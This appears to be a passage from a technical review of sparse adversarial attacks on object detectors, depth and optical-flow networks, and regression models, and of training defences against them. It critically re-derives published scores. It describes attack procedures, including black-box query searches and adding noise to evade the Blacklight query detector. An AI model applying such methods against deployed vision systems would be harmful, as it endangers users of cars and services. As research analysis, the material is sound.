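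The test set had 1,000 images of 500 by 500 pixels from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. *Code for paper 'Fooling Object Detectors'*, from another entry, gives the limits as 2% of the pixels, or 5,000 per image, in at most ten connected regions. The score for one image and one detector was

$$S=\Big(2-\frac{R}{5000}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{\min(B,\,B')}{B}\Big)$$

where $R$ is the number of changed pixels, and $B$ and $B'$ are the numbers of boxes before and after the attack. For example, an attack that changes 3,000 pixels and removes 8 of 10 boxes scores (2 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 1.12. Removing all ten boxes with the full 5,000 pixels scores only 1.00, while removing six with 500 pixels scores 1.14. Over 1,000 images, an entry could get at most 2,000 points per detector.

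Coordinate errors do not raise the score under this rule. An attack that moved all ten boxes to the wrong side of the picture would score zero, because the detector would still report ten boxes. An attack that turned every "bus" into a "truck" without changing the number of boxes would also score zero. New false boxes can cancel out removals, so an attack that deletes all ten original boxes but creates four false ones is scored as if it had removed six. *DetDak* says that using fewer patches also raised the score, but the formula counts only the total number of changed pixels.

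The formula also has no amplitude limit. A changed pixel can take any legal colour, so these attacks are sparse but not faint.

### Crosses and grids at object centres

*Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection* (Bao, 2020) describes the fourth-place entry, which places a cross on each object, with the two bars meeting at the centre of the object's box. Bao argues that the centre matters most because detectors learn to match boxes to objects around it, and that a long, thin cross affects a wider range of image features than a compact square with the same number of pixels. The attack therefore selects pixels by a geometric rule and uses gradients only to set their colours.

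For YOLOv4, the attack reduces the highest object confidence in the image. For Faster R-CNN, it first tries to reduce the highest object probability over all boxes. This rarely succeeds, and when it fails, the attack instead takes each box's highest object probability and reduces the average over all boxes. None of these objectives includes the box coordinates. The boxes may have moved as a side effect, but Bao doesn't measure this.

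Bao reports 1,610 points on YOLOv4, 1,174 on Faster R-CNN and 356 on the two unseen detectors. Because the pixel factor in the formula can't exceed 2, the attack must have removed at least 81% of the boxes per image on average for YOLOv4, and at least 59% for Faster R-CNN. No image can lose more than all its boxes, so the YOLOv4 score also means that the crosses changed at most 0.78% of the pixels on average, well below the 2% limit.

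The result on the unseen detectors is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether 356 is a sum or an average. The attack removed between 18% and 36% of the boxes if 356 is an average, or between 9% and 18% if it is a sum, so most boxes remained in either case.

The runner-up, *DPAttack* (Wu, Dai and Xia, 2020), used a wider range of shapes. It also centres its patches on the objects, but compares grids of thin lines with star-like "asteroids". Its objective sums the amount by which each score exceeds the threshold, over all candidate boxes and classes. It therefore penalises new false boxes too, but again leaves out the coordinates.

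| Patch shape | YOLOv4: pixels changed | YOLOv4: boxes left | YOLOv4: score | Faster R-CNN: pixels changed | Faster R-CNN: boxes left | Faster R-CNN: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 grid | 0.45% | 18.6% | 1,423 | 0.55% | 39.5% | 906 |
| 2×2 grid | 0.87% | 0% | 1,457 | 1.10% | 15.4% | 1,160 |
| 4×4 grid | 1.54% | 0% | 1,158 | 1.63% | 9.4% | 1,017 |
| Asteroid, scaled by 0.8 | 0.89% | 2.8% | 1,515 | 1.05% | 12.3% | 1,241 |

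A 1×1 grid has one horizontal and one vertical line, so it is a cross. It scored lower than Bao's crosses on both detectors, which suggests that line thickness and the search for colours matter as well as shape.

The figures for individual shapes warrant some caution. Wu and colleagues appear to have compared the shapes on only 52 images, since for every shape the share of images in which all boxes vanished is a multiple of 1/52, to within rounding. Some of the scores also don't fit the formula. When every box vanishes, the score depends only on the pixel count, so on YOLOv4 the 2×2 grid should have scored 1,565 instead of 1,457, and the 4×4 grid 1,230 instead of 1,158.

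Wu and colleagues reached 1,563 on YOLOv4 and 1,436 on Faster R-CNN by taking the best shape for each image. They apparently made separate images for the two detectors, since the pixel counts differ, whereas Bao optimised each cross against both detectors at once. Neither paper includes a random control, such as crosses of the same size in random colours. A cross through the middle of a small object covers some of the pixels the detector needs, so some boxes might vanish without optimisation.

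Both entries did better against YOLOv4 than against Faster R-CNN. Wu and colleagues attribute this to Faster R-CNN's architecture, which uses a finer feature map and pools features from the whole proposed region, so a local change affects less of the evidence for each box. *Fooling Object Detectors* (2021), which picks its pixels from a saliency map instead of a fixed pattern, offers a simpler explanation. The challenge's version of Faster R-CNN used a low confidence threshold, so an attack had to lower confidence further to delete a box. Consistent with this, that entry's score on Faster R-CNN rose as it changed more pixels, while its score on YOLOv4 fluctuated. Running both detectors at several thresholds would help separate these explanations.

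### Following the object's outline

A cross has the same shape whatever the object is. In *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023, a different team from the one behind *UniAda*) instead change pixels along the object's outline. They take the outline from a segmentation of the image, thin it to the permitted number of pixels, and optimise the colours by gradient descent. If this fails, they sample scattered pixels around the outline and try again.

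To justify the choice, they perturbed small areas of 500 images and measured how much each area contributed to an attack, on a scale from the least to the most effective area in the image. For Faster R-CNN, areas on the object's outline averaged 27%, compared with 23% inside the object and 11% outside it. For YOLOv3, the outline and the interior were almost equal, at 31.1% and 30.7%. The outline is a slightly better target than the interior, and both are much better than the background.

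The main test used 1,000 people in COCO photographs and changed at most 5% of each person's pixels. A person counted as detected if the detector reported a box with an IoU above 0.5 and sufficient confidence. The table shows the percentage of people detected.

| Detector | No attack | Square patch | 2×2 grid | Outline | Scattered pixels (PGD₀) | Outline, then scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
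| YOLOv3 | 92.1 | 11.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 85.0 | 28.3 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| DETR | 99.6 | 94.5 | 75.3 | 25.3 | 21.8 | 5.2 |
| Deformable DETR | 97.3 | 67.1 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Pixel placement matters a lot on the harder detectors. With the same number of pixels, a square patch hid about 5% of people from DETR and an outline hid about 75%. PGD₀, an older attack designed for classifiers, chooses scattered pixels without using outlines, and it did slightly better than the fixed outline on both DETR and Faster R-CNN. The combined method in the last column did best, but unlike PGD₀, it gets a second attempt at every person the first attempt failed to hide.

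The transformer-based DETR was the hardest of the four detectors in the table to attack, but Deformable DETR, which builds on it, was much easier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap could arise because DETR attends to the whole feature map while Deformable DETR samples a few points, or because the two train with different loss functions.

Unlike the challenge's 2% limit, which applies to the whole image, the 5% limit applies to the object. For a person who fills a tenth of the image, it allows changes to 0.5% of the image's pixels. Perturbations along outlines that changed about 15% of each object's pixels also transferred to 15 other detectors. They lowered the detection rate there by 12 or 22 percentage points on average, depending on which detectors they were originally made to attack.

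### Sparse attacks on keypoint detectors

CenterNet finds objects without proposing regions. For each class, it produces a heatmap that scores every location as a possible centre of an object of that class, and it predicts a box size for each centre. An attack can therefore target a few heatmap locations and use the gradients to choose which image pixels to change.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Category-wise Attack*, first tried to change the predicted class at every centre that CenterNet had detected. This changed the classes as intended, but CenterNet still found the objects. Sometimes a neighbouring location became the new centre and produced almost the same box. In other cases, two new centres appeared, one in the top half of a person and one in the bottom half.

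The first case is informative about regression because it shows that several locations can supply nearly identical coordinates for one object, so suppressing one of them doesn't move the box. The second case is different, because a box that fitted exactly the top half of a person would have an IoU of only 0.5 with the original, although Liao and colleagues write that IoU doesn't fall much there either.

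Their solution was to attack every location whose score exceeds a lower threshold than the detector's own, so that the likely replacements are among the targets. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors*, develop the method further. It adapts SparseFool, the attack on classifiers by Modas and colleagues, as follows:

1. Pick the class with the highest total score over its target locations.
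2. Compute a dense perturbation that changes the predicted class at those locations.
3. Approximate the decision boundary near the result by a flat surface.
4. Move the original image towards that surface by changing one input value at a time, which gives a sparse perturbation.
5. Drop the locations where the attack has worked, and repeat until none remain.

This is purely a classification attack, since the boundary in step 3 separates classes. Xie and colleagues measure the damage by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the fraction of reported boxes that are correct with the fraction of true objects the detector finds. A box is correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough.

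| Dataset | Version of CenterNet | Pixels changed | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PascalVOC | ResNet18 | 0.2% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| PascalVOC | DLA34 | 0.3% | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| COCO | ResNet18 | 0.4% | 0.28 | 0.027 |
| COCO | DLA34 | 0.7% | 0.37 | 0.030 |

On images of 512 by 512 pixels, 0.2% is about 520 pixels. The dense version of the attack changed 99% of the pixels and reduced mAP to between 0.002 and 0.07, so on PascalVOC the sparse attack nearly matched it while changing far fewer pixels. The sparse attack was slower, taking 33 to 216 seconds per image compared with 1 to 5 seconds for the dense one. Small objects were easier to attack than large ones, possibly because a large object has more heatmap locations to suppress.

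These pixel shares are smaller than those of the crosses and grids, but they aren't directly comparable because the detectors differ. Xie and colleagues also let the attack run until it succeeded, while the challenge entries fixed the shapes in advance. The mAP metric combines lost boxes, wrong labels and misplaced boxes into one score, and at an IoU threshold of 0.5 it doesn't register a sideways shift of less than a third of the box's width.

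All these figures are lower limits on what a white-box attacker could do. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes the standard evaluation of few-pixel attacks on classifiers, which runs two gradient attacks and a random search and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. The detector studies instead report each attack separately. Attackers who see only the outputs have had less success so far. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) reports removing predictions in 13% to 16% of cases by changing 0.5% of the pixels.

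### Measuring how far boxes move

To measure the effect on box coordinates directly, an attack should target the coordinates, and the results should report boxes that moved separately from boxes that vanished. Many studies combine the two. For example, *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (2022), which uses only the detector's outputs, counts an attack as successful if the IoU falls below 0.5 or the label is wrong.

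Zhang and colleagues come closest to a direct test. In one experiment they chose the perturbation to minimise the IoU between the predicted and true boxes, and measured the result by complete IoU, or CIoU:

$$\text{CIoU}=\text{IoU}-\frac{d^2}{c^2}-\alpha v$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two centres, $c$ is the diagonal of the smallest box that encloses both, and $\alpha v$ penalizes a difference in their aspect ratios. CIoU is negative for two boxes that don't touch. The table gives the mean CIoU over the same 1,000 people.

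| Detector | No attack | Square patch | 2×2 grid | Outline | Outline, then scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.824 | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.871 | 0.705 | 0.271 | 0.097 | 0.054 |
| DETR | 0.936 | 0.885 | 0.744 | 0.296 | 0.109 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.910 | 0.688 | 0.107 | 0.026 | 0.009 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the low values that their method moves boxes further from the true position, but missing boxes could also produce low values, because they count a missing box as 0, the same as a box with a negative CIoU. If 94 of 100 boxes vanished and the other six stayed exactly where they were, with a CIoU of 0.87, the mean would be 0.052, about what they report for the combined attack on Faster R-CNN.

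In the earlier test, where the attack tried to hide people, the fixed outline left 9.7% of people detectable by Faster R-CNN. If those boxes had kept their normal overlap and the others had counted as 0, the mean CIoU would have been 0.086, compared with 0.097 for the attack on the coordinates. This comparison is rough because the two attacks had different objectives. It doesn't prove that the boxes stayed in place, but disappearance alone could account for the result.

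High values in the table are easier to interpret, because they mean that few boxes moved or disappeared. For example, a square patch covering up to 5% of a person's pixels lowered DETR's mean CIoU only from 0.936 to 0.885. Zhang and colleagues claim that the combined method gave the best result on all nine detectors, but PGD₀ did slightly better on YOLOv3, with 0.0067 against 0.0078.

A small patch can cause a large coordinate error without deleting the box, as an example in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2021) shows. The attack builds small patches from soft-edged rectangles and optimises their shape, position and texture together. It weights each candidate box by its IoU with the target, so that it concentrates on the candidates most likely to become the final output. In a driving scene, Faster R-CNN still reported the target after the attack, but the box had an IoU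 of only 41% with the true one. If the box had kept the right size and slid sideways, it would be off by 42% of its width. One picture doesn't show how often such errors occur.

Some attacks include the box coordinates in the objective. *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (2023) observes that most earlier patch attacks targeted only the detector's classification part. It adds a "drifting" loss, which pushes the best-matching box away from its initial position until the two no longer overlap. This isn't quite the same as maximising the output shift, because moving the box further has no effect on the loss. A box just beside the object counts as equally successful as one in the far corner of the image.

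Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, increase the detector's total training loss, which includes a term for the box coordinates. They change the pixels inside all the detected boxes and stop when no boxes remain or the image reaches a set distortion. The attack lowered mAP (out of 100) from 40.02 to 0.05 for the largest version of YOLOv8 and from 27.90 to 0.10 for Faster R-CNN. They don't report how far boxes moved before vanishing or what share of the pixels changed. The attack is not sparse, because it perturbs whole boxes. A single box of 200 by 300 pixels fills 24% of a 500 by 500 image, twelve times the limit in the 2020 challenge.

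Following the linear theory, a cleaner experiment would target a single number, such as the width or horizontal position of one chosen candidate box. An attacker can rank the inputs by the absolute derivative of that number with respect to each input, as with a predicted house price. The attack could then maximise the shift in the number while keeping the box's score above the threshold and above the scores of rival boxes. Any displacement would then come from the regression outputs rather than from the detector reporting a different box. The results would need to give centre displacement and size error separately, along with the share of boxes that vanished anyway, because the boxes that survive an attack may be the ones it affected least.

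## Experiments where the attacker sees only the outputs

The operator of a car or an online service usually keeps the network's weights private. For an attacker with only black-box access, the simplest search works as follows:

1. Change a few values of the best attacked input found so far.
2. Submit the result and measure the output shift.
3. Keep the change if the shift grew, and otherwise discard it.
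4. Repeat until the queries run out.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) lists this kind of hill climbing as a common method for black-box attacks. According to *Sparse-RS* (2020), random search suits sparse attacks especially well because a limit on the number of changed pixels is difficult to handle even with gradient methods.

Step 3 is informative because the outputs are continuous. If altering one field moves a house's estimated price from $300,000 to $300,400, the attacker knows that the change helped and by how much. When a classifier returns only a label, the attacker has to work from the decision boundary instead, and *RLGPA* (2026) describes methods that walk along it at random or estimate the distance to it.

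An attacker can estimate the Jacobian through queries. Raising input $i$ by a small amount $h$ and dividing the change in every output by $h$ approximates column $J_i$. Estimating the whole matrix for a regressor with $M$ inputs therefore takes $M+1$ queries, after which all the column-based methods apply. This is 103 queries for a model with 102 inputs, but nearly a million for a colour image of 1,024 by 320 pixels.

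### False readings in a heat exchanger

Most of the recent query-based sparse attacks target classifiers, detectors or segmentation networks, as the overview in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) illustrates. A limited search for attacks on regressors found one from 2025 or 2026. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four networks that replace a slow simulation of a heat exchanger. Each network takes 102 inputs: the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall. It returns the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points, or 15,908 numbers in total.

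The attacker may replace each of $k$ inputs with any value within one standard deviation of that input's mean. This restricts the new value but not the size of the change, so an input that starts two standard deviations below its mean can move by up to three standard deviations.

The search uses differential evolution, as did the one-pixel attacks of Su and colleagues. Each candidate lists $k$ positions and $k$ replacement values. The algorithm makes a new candidate by adding a random fraction of the difference between two others to the best one so far. With $40k$ candidates and up to 150 generations, an attack needs up to about 6,000 queries when changing one position and 60,000 when changing ten.

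The table gives the percentage of 310 test cases in which the output shift exceeded 30% of the original output's length.

| Network | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4 | 13.1 | 22.6 | 36.1 |
| NOMAD | 8.6 | 22.6 | 47.7 | 62.3 |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1 | 94.5 | 100 | 100 |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |

Random changes under the same limits succeeded in at most 8.7% of cases. For three inputs of S-DeepONet, they succeeded in 1.0% of cases, compared with 94.5% for the search. However, the random control had only 50 tries per case, while the search could make thousands, which may explain part of the gap.

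The results support the Jacobian theory. S-DeepONet processes the heat flux values in sequence, and the last few affect its output most. The search concentrated on those, and how often it picked each value had a correlation of 0.99 with the length of that value's Jacobian column. POD-DeepONet is sensitive almost entirely to one input, so letting the attack change more inputs hardly helped. At a lower threshold of 20%, the attack's success rate even fell from 73.6% with three inputs to 71.9% with five. As with the wine data, this drop means the attack wasn't optimal.

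Using gradients did not always help the attacker. On S-DeepONet with three or more inputs, the search succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases, while a standard gradient attack succeeded in 6% to 44%. On NOMAD with ten inputs, the gradient attack did better in that comparison, with 82% against 66% for the search.

However, Roy and colleagues measure the shift from the network's original prediction, and part of that shift may be physically correct. For three of the four networks, every successful one-input attack changed the inlet velocity or temperature. The limits allow an attacker to raise the velocity by 19%, from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second. Pressure losses in turbulent flow grow roughly with the square of the velocity, so an accurate simulation would show them rising by about 42%. Pressure also had the largest relative shifts of any output. A false velocity reading still misleads the plant's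 operator, because the real flow hasn't changed, but the network isn't at fault if it responds correctly to that reading.

### How BadPart estimates a useful direction

An image has far more values to test. A patch of 80 by 80 colour pixels contains 19,200, so measuring them one at a time would take 19,201 queries for one gradient on one image. *BadPart* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests many values at once instead. It attacks depth networks, which estimate each pixel's distance from the camera, and optical-flow networks, which estimate how far and in which direction each pixel moves between two video frames.

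The attack looks for a single patch, in any legal colours, that works on any image. The search has six steps:

1. Fill the patch with vertical stripes in random colours.
2. Pick a small square inside the patch, which covers 2.5% of the patch at first and less later on.
3. Generate 20 random patterns, each of which moves every colour value in the square up or down by the same amount, initially 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
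4. Query the network with each pattern and score the pattern by how much it raises or lowers the average output shift.
5. Add up the patterns, each weighted by its score, and change the square in the resulting direction.
6. Test the patch on five other images. If the shift hasn't reached a new high, move to another square and make the patterns slightly weaker.

Unlike simple hill climbing, the printed algorithm doesn't undo a change that fails the last test.

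The weighted sum in step 5 estimates the gradient. If raising a colour value increases the shift, patterns that raise it score higher on average than patterns that lower it, so the sum raises that value. The other values in the square add noise to the estimate. For a linear network and a square with 480 values, a plain weighted sum of 20 patterns has a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with the true gradient, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the patterns covered the whole patch, the similarity would be only 0.03.

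A small square also contains less of the total gradient. If the sensitivity is even across the patch, the two effects cancel for steps of equal length, so in this idealised case the squares help only if the attacker picks good ones. After 100 rounds at random positions, BadPart favours the parts of the patch where the output shift is already large. In a test with 300,000 queries on the depth network Monodepth2, this rule alone raised the shift from 38 to 55 metres, and two adjustments to the scores raised it to 60 metres.

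### Shifts in depth and optical flow

Cheng and colleagues attacked four depth networks and three optical-flow networks on driving scenes, with patches nominally covering 1%, 2% or 3% of the image. They optimised each patch on 100 scenes and tested it on 100 others, with a limit of a million queries. They adapted three attacks on classifiers as baselines: GenAttack, a genetic algorithm; HardBeat, designed for classifiers that return only a label; and Patch-RS, the patch version of the random search in *Sparse-RS*.

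The table gives mean output shifts for the 2% patch, in metres for the four depth networks and in pixels for the three flow networks.

| Network | GenAttack | HardBeat | Patch-RS | BadPart | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 0.01 | 19.6 | 78.5 | 89.8 | 91.0 |
| DepthHints | 0.76 | 3.9 | 55.3 | 70.4 | 90.2 |
| SQLDepth | 0.43 | 0.2 | 39.9 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
| PlaneDepth | 1.71 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 46.9 | 90.2 |
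| FlowNetC | 4.08 | 3.6 | 448 | 1,212 | 3,585 |
| FlowNet2 | 1.65 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 32.4 | 725 |
| PWC-Net | 1.73 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 149 |

These figures compare the attacked output with the output for a plain black patch in the same place, so the value before the attack is zero by definition. This separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the scene. The averages include only the output pixels inside the patch.

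BadPart was nearly as effective as the white-box attack on Monodepth2 and SQLDepth but much less effective on all the flow networks. The white-box attack shifted the predicted depth by 90 to 91 metres on three depth networks, which is probably near the largest distance those networks can output. BadPart caused FlowNetC to predict motions longer than the image's 1,024-pixel width. An operator could catch errors of that size with a simple range check.

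Small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better than another. The paper reports two different shifts, 66 and 75 metres, for a 2% patch on Monodepth2 after 300,000 queries. With the same number of queries, Patch-RS also beat BadPart once, with a shift of 36 metres against 20 for a 1% patch on the same model.

Against a regressor, an attack with fewer queries produces a smaller shift but does not necessarily fail. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack on a classifier as a failure if the queries run out before the label changes. On Monodepth2, BadPart's 2% patch caused a shift of 1.9 metres after 1,000 queries, 12 metres after 30,000 and 19 metres after 50,000. When the attacker optimised the patch for a single image, the shift reached 24 metres after 30,000 queries.

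Cheng and colleagues also attacked a Google service that estimates depth in portraits. With 50,000 queries on ten images, they found a patch covering about 2% of the picture that lowered the estimated depth of the patched area by 43.5%, from 0.431 to 0.243. They give these values in centimetres, but a relative depth scale seems more likely, since 0.431 centimetres would put the patched area only about 4 millimetres from the camera. The test took less than four hours. It shows that the method works on a deployed service without access to its weights.

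### How a small patch affects distant pixels

Earlier white-box work had shown that the damage can extend well beyond the patch. In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) optimised patches to reverse the direction of the estimated motion. In one example, a patch covering 0.53% of the image disturbed the flow in about half of it. On average, a 0.5% patch raised FlowNetC's error from 14.6 to 40.3 pixels. For depth estimation, Cheng and colleagues published a white-box patch attack in 2022. The white-box attack used as a reference in BadPart shifted the estimated distance of the patched area by 55 to 90 metres with a 1% patch.

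A patch can affect distant outputs because each output depends on a region of the input, called its receptive field. A convolution with a 3 by 3 filter combines only neighbouring pixels, but stacking such layers widens the region, and halving the resolution doubles the reach of every later layer. FlowNetC's encoder-decoder design compresses the images into a coarse map and then expands it, so an error in one cell of the map can spread over a large part of the output. Ranjan and colleagues blamed this design because networks that refine a coarse estimate in stages were much less affected.

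Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, disagreed that the encoder-decoder design explains the vulnerability. FlowNetS is also an encoder-decoder, yet a patch covering 2.1% of the image, at the worst position, raised its error only from 14.3 to 17.4 pixels, while FlowNetC's error rose from 11.5 to 52.7. The main difference is that FlowNetC has a correlation layer, which matches features in one frame to features in the next. Each of those features covers only 31 by 31 pixels, so a feature inside a patch 102 pixels wide may contain only the patch. If the patch has a repeating pattern, the feature matches several places equally well, and later layers spread the resulting errors to the surrounding area.

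Two experiments support this explanation. When Schrodi and colleagues replaced the correlation layer's output with the values from a run with a random-noise patch, the error fell from 26.0 to 12.7 pixels. A striped patch they drew by hand, without optimisation, raised FlowNetC's error to 46.1 pixels at the worst position. Widening the features' receptive field to 103 pixels and using a newer training procedure limited the error under the same patch to 13.1 pixels. A wide receptive field before the matching step therefore seems to protect the network, although the new training may account for some of the improvement.

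An attacker may not need to query FlowNetC. The striped patch requires no queries, and a patch that Ranjan and colleagues optimised on two other networks raised FlowNetC's error from 14.6 to 86.1 pixels.

The large white-box shift on PWC-Net in BadPart's table is consistent with the network's apparent robustness in the earlier work, because a shift of 149 pixels confined to 2% of the image adds only about 3 pixels to the average over the whole image. The 5.3-pixel shift from BadPart's own attack would add about 0.1 pixels. Whether a network counts as robust to patches depends on where researchers measure the error.

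### Choosing pixels by cause in object detectors

*Out-of-the-box* describes BlackCAtt, a black-box attack that first looks for the pixels responsible for a detection. The tool ReX masks different parts of the image and ranks the pixels by how much the detection depends on them. It then extracts a small set of pixels that preserves the detection even when all other pixels are masked. For the detector YOLOv11, 62% of these sets extended beyond the object's bounding box.

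The sparse version of BlackCAtt picks several of the highest-ranked points in the set, adds a soft-edged spot of noise around each, and uses the detector's scores to adjust the attack. The table compares it with Sparse-RS, with each limited to changing 0.5% of the pixels.

| Test | BlackCAtt: removed | BlackCAtt: queries | Sparse-RS: removed | Sparse-RS: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11, several detections | 16.0% | 189 | 13.0% | 383 |
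| YOLOv11, one detection | 58.2% | 133 | 76.9% | 432 |

BlackCAtt removed more predictions than Sparse-RS only in images with several detections. On images with one detection, Sparse-RS did clearly better on YOLOv11 and slightly better on RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, where it removed 18.0% of predictions and BlackCAtt removed 17.4%.

The query averages understate how many model calls BlackCAtt needs, because the table excludes the roughly 2,125 further calls per image used to find the responsible pixels. With these included, an attack on an image with several detections needs about 2,300 calls, six times as many as Sparse-RS. An attacker can reuse the pixel set for other attacks on the same image, such as adding a false detection. The averages also seem to leave out failed attempts. Each attack could run for 3,500 iterations, and if 87% of the Sparse-RS attempts had used them all,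 the average would exceed 3,000.

In scenes with several objects, both attacks failed in more than four-fifths of cases. A better search might still defeat the detector. *Out-of-the-box* suggests that an image may contain several separate sets of pixels, each enough for the detection, while BlackCAtt attacks only one.

### Query limits, rounding and repeated queries

The attacks on the heat exchanger and depth networks show that an attacker can cause large output shifts without knowing the weights if the operator returns precise outputs and allows enough queries. *STROKE* (2026) notes that every query takes time, costs money and may run into a rate limit. At one query per second, BadPart would need 14 hours for 50,000 queries and nearly 12 days for a million.

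Rounding the outputs would hinder an attack less when the network returns thousands of numbers than when it returns one. If a service rounds house prices to the nearest $1,000, shifting the prediction by $400 will often leave the rounded price unchanged, and the attacker will have to try larger steps. If an attack raises every estimated depth by 0.1 metres and the service rounds to whole metres, about a tenth of the pixels will move to the next metre, and the average over all pixels will still rise by about 0.1 metres. Neither Roy and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues include rounding in their attack setting.

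An operator may also notice a long series of similar queries. Blacklight, a defence originally designed for classifiers, computes a short fingerprint of each query and raises an alarm if the fingerprint matches an earlier one. Cheng and colleagues added random noise to every query, and Blacklight detected none of them in attacks of up to 800,000 queries. But they tested it on the version of BadPart that optimises one patch over many scenes. An attack on a single image has to submit nearly the same picture thousands of times, so this kind of defence is more likely to detect it.

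## Trials of training and smoothing defences

Watching for suspicious queries does nothing against an attacker who already has the weights. Other defences change the training to make the regressor less sensitive, average its outputs over noisy inputs, or clean the input first. Many trials of these defences used only dense attacks, so they give little evidence about an attacker who makes a large change to one or two inputs.

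### Capping how far each layer can stretch a change

The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU activations never lengthen the difference between two vectors, so the whole network can amplify a perturbation by at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. Spectral normalisation caps the amplification of an $m$-layer network at a target $L$ by capping every layer's spectral norm at $\sqrt[m]{L}$ during training. With three layers and a target of 8, for example, each layer may at most double a vector's length.

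Gupta and colleagues retrained their four tabular networks this way and repeated the dense $\ell_2$ attack. The table gives the output shift at the lower of the two budgets they tried for each dataset.

| Predicted quantity | Budget | Shift, ordinary training | Shift, spectral normalisation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.017 | 86% |
| Abalone age | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 69% |
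| Flight arrival | 0.1 | 0.0118 | 0.0091 | 23% |
| Power output | 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0039 | 3% |

The results were probably uneven because some networks were steeper than others to begin with. For the ordinary networks, the shift divided by the budget was about 7 on abalone, 1.2 on wine, 0.12 on flight and 0.04 on power, so a cap had less steepness to remove from the last two.

A smaller shift alone doesn't make the defence a success, because a network that gave every wine the same score would have a shift of zero. Gupta and colleagues report neither the target $L$ nor the error of the normalised networks on clean data, so the loss of accuracy is unknown.

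Their relative error measure hints at a loss of clean accuracy on the flight data. The measure equals $2s/(2e+s)$ for a record with clean error $e$ to which the attack adds $s$. If $e$ had stayed the same, reducing every $s$ by 23% would have lowered the measure by at most 23%, but it fell by 46%, from 0.91 to 0.49. The clean error therefore probably rose, by about half if the averages are a fair guide, though a change in how the shifts are spread over the flights could also explain part of the drop. The other three datasets show no such sign.

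If the dense attack in the trial came close to the worst case, moving one field by 0.1 could not shift the wine score by much more than 0.017 on average, because that move is also a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 0.1. But a sparse attacker would often move a field by a standard deviation or more, and the trial tested budgets only up to 0.2.

### Penalising unstable predictions

An earlier defence, from Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, adds a penalty to the training loss instead of constraining the weights. Its starting point is that a regressor's output should change somewhat when the input changes, so penalising all variation would make the network too flat. The loss for a record $x$ with true value $y$ is

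$$\big(y-f(x)\big)^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\Big[\,d^2\cdot\mathbf{1}\{|d|>|y-y'|\}\Big],\qquad d=f(x)-f(x+\Delta)$$

Here $y'$ is the true value of the most similar record in the training data, and $\Delta$ is a random change whose maximum size is proportional to the distance between the two records. If a house and its nearest neighbour in the data sold for \$300,000 and \$310,000, the penalty applies only when a random change moves the prediction by more than \$10,000. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the average is estimated from 100 random samples.

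Nguyen and Raff trained small networks with one hidden layer and attacked them with ten gradient steps, which could move every input by up to 0.1 after normalisation. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Predicted quantity | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | Penalty, clean | Penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 | 48.9 | 14.8 | 25.0 |
| Murders per community | 1,840 | 2,010 | 252 | 287 |
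| Position of a CT slice | 94 | 522 | 145 | 321 |
| Malware risk score | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.062 | 0.251 |
| Ship compressor wear | 0.00034 | 0.0173 | 0.00031 | 0.0118 |
| Ship turbine wear | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.00016 | 0.0127 |

The penalty showed its clearest benefit on the house-price data, where it halved the error under attack and barely raised the clean error. On the CT data, it raised the clean error by 54%. On the murder data, the error under attack fell sevenfold, but the clean error fell by the same factor, so most of the gain came from correcting a poor fit. On the malware data, a simpler penalty on the gradient of the loss did better, with an error under attack of 0.157.

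None of these attacks was sparse. If the network is nearly linear around a record and the threshold is ignored, the average penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared derivatives, so a single very sensitive input raises it. But the random samples stay close to the record, so the penalty does not directly limit the network's response to a larger change.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the derivatives directly. Their penalty is based on the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, whose square is the sum of all the squared column lengths:

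$$\|J\|_F^2=\sum_i\|J_i\|_2^2$$

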